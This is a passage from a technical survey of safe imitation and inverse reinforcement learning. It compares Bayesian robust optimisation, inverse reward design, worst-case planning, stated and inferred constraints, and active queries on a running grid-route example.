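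In the two-route example, suppose the weights have length 1 and the prior is uniform over their directions. Nine of the ten journeys from A go through white, as before. The posterior probability that white is the better route from B is about 53 per cent with β = 10 and more than 99 per cent with β = 1. A demonstrator with β = 10 would take red once in ten trips only if the two routes from A were almost equally good, and the weights that make them almost equal disagree about which route is better from B. With β = 1, the red journey could easily be a mistake, so most of the probability lies on weights that clearly favour white from A. Much of the resulting confidence about B comes from the prior, because 95 per cent of all directions that favour white from A also favour white from B.

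Many methods then plan for the average reward under the posterior. This maximises the average return, because a policy's return is linear in the reward, but it ignores the uncertainty. In the example, the average weights point in the direction (3, −1) for either value of β, because the prior is symmetric and the components perpendicular to that direction cancel. Gradient ascent from zero moves in the same direction. The agent therefore always takes white from B, whether that choice has a 53 or a 99 per cent probability of being right.

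The prior can favour some behaviour without the analyst intending it. Lazzati and Metelli proved that a common prior, which treats all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely, can make some policies more likely than others before any demonstration. They proposed priors that treat the relevant policies alike in the demonstrator's environment, and derived a formula for the average reward that needs neither sampling nor planning. Suppose a deterministic demonstrator visits 100 states, and each appears in a demonstration with probability at least 0.1. Then about 76 sufficiently long demonstrations give the exact average reward with 95 per cent confidence.

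This removes most of the computation, but it doesn't help with unseen states. For a deterministic demonstrator, the formula treats all actions in an unvisited state alike. For a soft demonstrator, the theorem requires the demonstrator to reach every state. Lazzati and Metelli tested the approach only in small grid simulations.

### Balancing the average against the worst cases

Bayesian robust optimisation for imitation learning (BROIL), the method of Brown and colleagues, uses the whole posterior. It maximises

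λ × (average result) + (1 − λ) × (conditional value at risk),

where conditional value at risk at level α is the average over the worst 1 − α share of cases. Here the cases are the rewards in the posterior, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the average matters.

Suppose a white cell has reward −1, and a red cell has reward −4 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Both possible red rewards are consistent with a demonstrator who always takes white from A. From B, the white route returns −6 and the red route returns −5.6 on average, so a learner with λ = 1 goes through red. With α = 0.9, the conditional value at risk is −20 for red and −6 for white, so the learner takes white for any λ below about 0.97.

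BROIL is a linear programme over occupancy measures, like LPAL. Let pᵢ be the probability of sampled reward i, and ψᵢ(x) the result of occupancy measure x under that reward. The programme is:

maximise λ Σ pᵢψᵢ(x) + (1 − λ)[σ − Σ pᵢzᵢ/(1 − α)] over x, σ and z, subject to

- zᵢ ≥ σ − ψᵢ(x) and zᵢ ≥ 0 for every sampled reward i
- the Bellman flow constraints on x.

The variable zᵢ measures how far the result under reward i falls below σ. At the optimum, σ separates the worst 1 − α of the cases from the rest, and the bracket equals the average of those worst cases. With 2,000 equally likely samples and α = 0.95, this is the average over the worst 100. On a 60 by 60 grid, solving the programme took about two minutes on a laptop, not counting posterior sampling.

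The result ψᵢ is either the policy's return under reward i (the absolute form) or that return minus the demonstrator's return under the same reward (the regret form). If λ is 0 and α is so close to 1 that only the worst sample counts, the regret form becomes the game underlying LPAL, with the adversary restricted to the sampled rewards.

The two forms produced different paths in the red-and-white grid, where the only demonstration stayed on white. With λ = 0, the absolute form's path took a short cut through a red cell at the far right. White cells probably carry a penalty too, so a long detour through white does very badly under some plausible rewards. The regret form's path avoided red completely when λ was small. Rewards that penalize white also lower the demonstrator's return, so they count less against a detour, but rewards that penalize red heavily count fully because the demonstrator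 never entered it. As λ rose, the regret form's path used red more, and at λ = 1 both forms produced the short cut that was best for the average reward.

The demonstrations don't determine λ, α or the form of the objective, so the user has to choose them. Brown and colleagues argue that a car should treat an unfamiliar object in the road as a hazard, while a robot vacuum cleaner need not be very cautious about an unfamiliar floor pattern. They also state that BROIL does not guarantee safety and that its policies may not match a person's idea of cautious behaviour.

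#### A version for continuous problems

The linear programme needs a finite list of states and known transition probabilities. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* needs neither, because it improves a policy in small steps from sampled trajectories. At each step, it weights each sampled reward by its probability multiplied by [λ + (1 − λ)/(1 − α)] if the current policy does badly under that reward, and by λ otherwise. With λ = 0.15 and α = 0.9, a reward in the worst tenth gets about 58 times as much weight as an equally likely one outside it.

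One experiment closely resembles the problem at B. A simulated robot arm had to reach a target on a table with one region of unknown value. The learner saw five pairs of demonstrations, with the better one in each pair labeled, and none entered the region. The weight on the region therefore ranged from −1 to 1 across the posterior. The researchers then moved the target so that the region was sometimes in the way. The table gives average step counts per 200-step test episode.

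| Method | Steps in the unknown region | Steps at the target |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 11.3 | 39.9 |
| GAIL | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| Risk-averse version of GAIL | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| Planning for the most likely reward | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| Planning for the average reward | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| BROIL objective, λ = 0.15 | 1.7 | 102.0 |

GAIL and its risk-averse version rarely entered the region but also rarely reached the target. Planning for the average reward reached the target but entered the region much more often, because the average weight on the region happened to be positive. The last two rows give the most useful comparison because both methods used the same posterior and differed mainly in the objective, although the comparison covers only three training runs per method.

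In a litter-collecting task, the policy trained with the BROIL objective collected 8.4 pieces per episode, against 3.4 for the best alternative, and spent 0.1 steps in the forbidden border, against 1.2. In the Atari game *Boxing*, it landed 23.9 more hits than it received, while no alternative exceeded 1.7. These results use the best value of λ for each task, so a user who has to choose λ in advance may do worse. Training could also become unstable when λ was close to zero. In a navigation task, λ = 0 gave a lower average and a worse tail than λ = 0.2.

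### Planning for the worst plausible reward

A designer who writes a reward by hand can leave the same gaps as a demonstrator. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot whose designer tested it only on grass and dirt. When the robot then encounters lava, it may drive into it, because the written reward gives lava an arbitrary value.

Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence about the true one. It assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward if the behaviour it produces in the training environment scores well under the true reward. In one approximation, which connects this method to MaxEnt IRL, the robot works out the feature counts that the written reward would produce in training, then computes the MaxEnt posterior as if it had seen β demonstrations with those counts. Lava never appears in training, so every weight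 on lava explains the evidence equally well, and the posterior for that weight is the same as the prior.

The robot then plans for the worst of the sampled rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered two ways to do this. The first picks the single reward that is worst for the whole trajectory, and they point out that Syed and colleagues' linear programme can solve this version. The second picks the worst reward separately at every step. Suppose a route crosses a black cell and a blue cell, and one is worth 10 and the other −10, but the robot doesn't know which. The route totals 0 under either reward, so the first method scores it 0. The second scores it −20 because it counts each cell as −10.

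In preliminary comparisons, the step-by-step version avoided lava more reliably. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest this is because a small sample may contain no single reward that penalizes every risky terrain. In the main tests, lava covered 5 per cent of the new map. The robot reliably avoided it when each terrain had its own feature. It also avoided lava when it had only 50 numerical observations per cell and no lava feature, as long as the designer's reward was linear in those observations. It did worse when the designer's reward used the output of a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

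In *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018) drop the probabilities and keep every linear reward under which the expert's return is within ε of the best possible. They then choose the policy with the highest worst-case return over that set. In their example, an expert takes a top route worth 100 under one basis reward and 70 under another, while a bottom route is worth 90 under both. LPAL chooses the top route because the bottom one does worse than the expert on the first reward. With ε = 25, both rewards are in the set, so the worst-case method chooses the bottom route, which guarantees 90 instead of 70.

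The method requires the new environment to have the same features as the old one and ε to be large enough to include the true reward. Huang and colleagues prove that their exact algorithm runs in polynomial time, but it can be slow in practice. They also give an iterative algorithm that solves planning problems in every round and whose error shrinks like 1/√T after T rounds. They report that in both discrete and continuous tests, the trained agent avoided potentially harmful states and imitated the expert elsewhere.

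#### The worst case compared with what?

The result of worst-case planning depends on what the learner measures. Suppose all ten journeys from A went through white, the demonstrator is optimal, and each weight lies between −1 and 1. Then the plausible rewards are those with 3w_white ≥ w_red. The table shows what a learner starting at B does under three versions of the worst case.

| Quantity whose worst case the learner improves | Probability of white from B |
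|---|---|
| Its return | 0 |
| Its return minus the demonstrator's return from A | 0.5 |
| Its shortfall from the best policy for each reward | 0.875 |

The first version, which is Huang and colleagues' objective with ε = 0, always chooses the red route. Under the worst plausible reward, the red cell gives −1 and each white cell gives −1/3, so the red route returns −1 and the white route returns −2. The third version mostly chooses the white route, because choosing red by mistake could lower the learner's return by 7, while choosing white by mistake could lower it by only 1.

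The permitted range of rewards matters as much. If a red cell could be worth less than −6 while white cells were limited to −1 or above, the first version would always take white. Worst-case planning avoids a hazard only if the set of rewards includes ones that make the hazard bad enough. In their work on average rewards, Lazzati and Metelli criticise worst-case methods on similar grounds. They argue that rewards must be limited, because otherwise the worst-case shortfall of any policy can be infinite, but that it is unclear what bias a particular limit introduces. They add that minimising the worst shortfall is computationally hard in general.

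Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, generalize the worst-case approach. They measure how much performance an application could lose because the reward is not fully known, and choose the answer that does best under the worst reward that fits. Their algorithm covers one kind of application, judging which of two policies is preferable, and they prove bounds on the data and computation it needs. In such a comparison at B, white could be up to 7 better than red or up to 1 worse.

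#### Is it too cautious?

The main objection to worst-case planning is that it is too cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot avoids not only lava but also unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold. Brown and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy motorway.

Huang and colleagues reply that some of this pessimism comes from choosing a new worst reward at every step, and that using one reward for the whole problem is less extreme. BROIL goes further: it weights bad rewards by their probability instead of planning for the single worst one, and it also gives some weight to the average. Neither approach removes the basic difficulty that if the evidence about a pot of gold and a pool of lava is the same, any rule that avoids one will avoid the other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that robots would need to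 ask the designer.

### Constraints that the designer states

If the designer already knows what the agent must not do, the learner can follow that rule without having to infer it. LPAL can include a limit on red cells as one more linear constraint. Suppose half the trips start at B, both colours have a basis reward of −1, and the designer forbids red. The learner then always takes white. It crosses 4.5 white cells on average, compared with the demonstrator's 2.7, so the smallest gap falls from −0.17 to −1.8, which is the drawback of the rule if red turns out to be harmless.

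*Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) handles rules about probabilities, such as a limit on the chance of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps. It adds a model checker, a program that calculates this probability from the transition model, to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. If a candidate policy breaks the limit, a second program finds a counterexample, which is a set of unsafe paths whose total probability exceeds the limit. The learner then looks for reward weights under which the demonstrator earns more reward than the safe policies found so far, and those policies earn more than the counterexamples.

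The search starts from a policy that already obeys the rule, such as staying in the first cell. The final policy also obeys the rule, and its feature counts are at least as close to the demonstrator's as the starting policy's. In the worst case, the method returns the starting policy, which may be useless.

A test on an 8 by 8 grid shows why safe demonstrations do not guarantee a safe policy. All 10,000 demonstrations reached the goal without entering an unsafe cell. Ordinary apprenticeship learning found a reward that was high at the goal but hardly distinguished unsafe cells from their neighbours, and its policy entered an unsafe cell 82.6 per cent of the time. When the probability of entering an unsafe cell was limited to 20 per cent, the new method's policy entered one 19.0 per cent of the time.

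Zhou and Li also used the cart-pole problem, in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps. A state was unsafe if the pole tilted at least 20 degrees while the cart was far to the same side.

| Policy | Chance of an unsafe state | Average steps upright |
|---|---|---|
| Apprenticeship learning alone | 49.1% | 165 |
| Limit of 25% | 9.3% | 136 |
| Limit of 10% | 7.2% | 136 |
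| Limit of 5% | 0.04% | 83 |
| Safest possible policy | 0.0% | 8 |

A moderate limit therefore removed most of the risk with a moderate loss of performance. The trade-off was worse for a car that had to climb a hill under speed limits. When the chance of speeding was limited to 30 per cent, the car needed 64 steps on average instead of 54, and at 20 per cent it never reached the top.

In both problems, the researchers built the transition model from sampled data, so the guarantee holds for the model but not necessarily for the simulator. The rule must also specify the hazard, because a limit on red cells doesn't apply to black ones.

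### Constraints inferred from demonstrations

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to learn the rule itself. They assume that the reward is known and look for the prohibitions that best explain the demonstrations. The MaxEnt model gives N demonstrated paths the probability

P(D | C) = Π exp(R(ζ)) / Z(C)ᴺ,

where C is a set of forbidden state-action pairs and Z(C) sums exp(R) over the paths that C still permits. Forbidding something lowers Z(C), which makes the remaining paths more probable. The best single constraint is therefore the one that rules out the most probability without ruling out any demonstration.

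Suppose the known reward is −1 per coloured cell, as it might be for someone in a hurry. The model then gives the red route from A a probability of 88 per cent on each trip. Ten trips in a row by the white route would have a probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, compared with 1 if red is forbidden, so the demonstrations are strong evidence that red is forbidden.

Demonstrations can reveal a constraint only if it blocks paths that the known reward makes attractive. If the known reward for red were −10, the model would already predict white on more than 99.9 per cent of trips, so forbidding red would barely improve its fit to the demonstrations. Constraints on black cells that nobody could reach from A would not improve the fit at all.

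Even a strong inference at A may not determine the choice at B. A rule forbidding only the red cell near A explains the ten journeys exactly as well as a rule forbidding all red cells, but only the second applies at B. Scobee and Sastry allow both kinds of constraint, so the analyst needs a further reason to prefer the general one.

The method also requires that every demonstration respect the constraint and that the reward be known beforehand. A single red journey out of ten prevents the learner from forbidding red, even if that journey was a mistake. The reward can be a simple goal such as saving time, or it can come from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning before the constraint appeared. For example, Scobee and Sastry learned a reward from people walking through an empty space, then used it to detect an obstacle from how people walked later.

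Adding a constraint that no demonstration breaks cannot lower the likelihood of the demonstrations, so the best-fitting set of constraints would forbid everything the demonstrator did not do. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes Scobee and Sastry's greedy procedure, which starts with no constraints and repeatedly adds the one that raises the likelihood most. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds a penalty for the size of the set. Someone has to choose the penalty's weight, and the learner will forbid harmless actions if it is too light or miss real prohibitions if it is too heavy.

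### More informative data

The most direct remedy is to collect evidence about the choice that the demonstrations leave open, which need not include a demonstration from B. Suppose the demonstrator is optimal, always takes white from A, and elsewhere prefers nine white cells to one red. Then 3w_white ≥ w_red and 9w_white ≥ w_red, and averaging these gives 6w_white ≥ w_red. White is then at least as good as red from B, although no demonstration began there. Huang and colleagues combine experts in this way, keeping only the rewards that are plausible for every expert in that expert's own environment. The experts must share a reward, as in Cao and colleagues' theorem about several environments.

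Collecting such data can be expensive, and environments that resemble each other add little, as Villin and colleagues' experiments showed.

#### Unsafe examples

Demonstrators usually show how to succeed, because failures can destroy equipment or hurt someone. Zhou and Li describe earlier work that modified the maximum-entropy method to learn from failures as well, by matching the successful demonstrations while moving away from the failed ones. They object that this approach needs many failed demonstrations. Their own method replaces these with counterexamples generated by a model checker. This avoids real accidents, but someone must first specify what counts as unsafe.

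Unsafe examples are easier to obtain from ranked demonstrations. In the litter-collecting task, one of the three ranked pairs showed that entering the border was undesirable. But rankings alone did not make the behaviour safe. When the robot planned for the most likely or the average reward from the same rankings, it still spent 1.2 steps per episode in the border.

#### Questions to the demonstrator

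A learner that can ask an expert does not have to guess what to do in unseen states. In DAgger (2011), an expert repeatedly labels the correct action in states the learner reaches, so those states are no longer unseen. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* points out that DAgger and its safer variants always assume access to an expert supervisor. Huang and colleagues describe a related approach in which a person corrects the agent over a series of tasks, whenever its policy is far from the best one. The number of corrections has a proven limit, but the person has to keep watching, and each correction comes after a bad choice.

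Asking before acting is safer, and the posterior can show which choices to ask about. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) builds on inverse reward design by adding queries. In the two-route example with β = 10, the posterior was split 53 to 47 over which route from B is better, so that choice is an obvious one to ask about.

A less direct question may or may not settle the choice from B, depending on the answer. Suppose an optimal demonstrator always takes white from A, and the learner asks the demonstrator whether they would rather cross one white cell or one red one. If they prefer red, then w_red ≥ w_white. Combined with 3w_white ≥ w_red, this means white cells can't have a negative reward. Six of them are therefore at least as good as three, so white is the right choice from B. If they prefer white, the choice from B is still open, and the learner has to ask another question.
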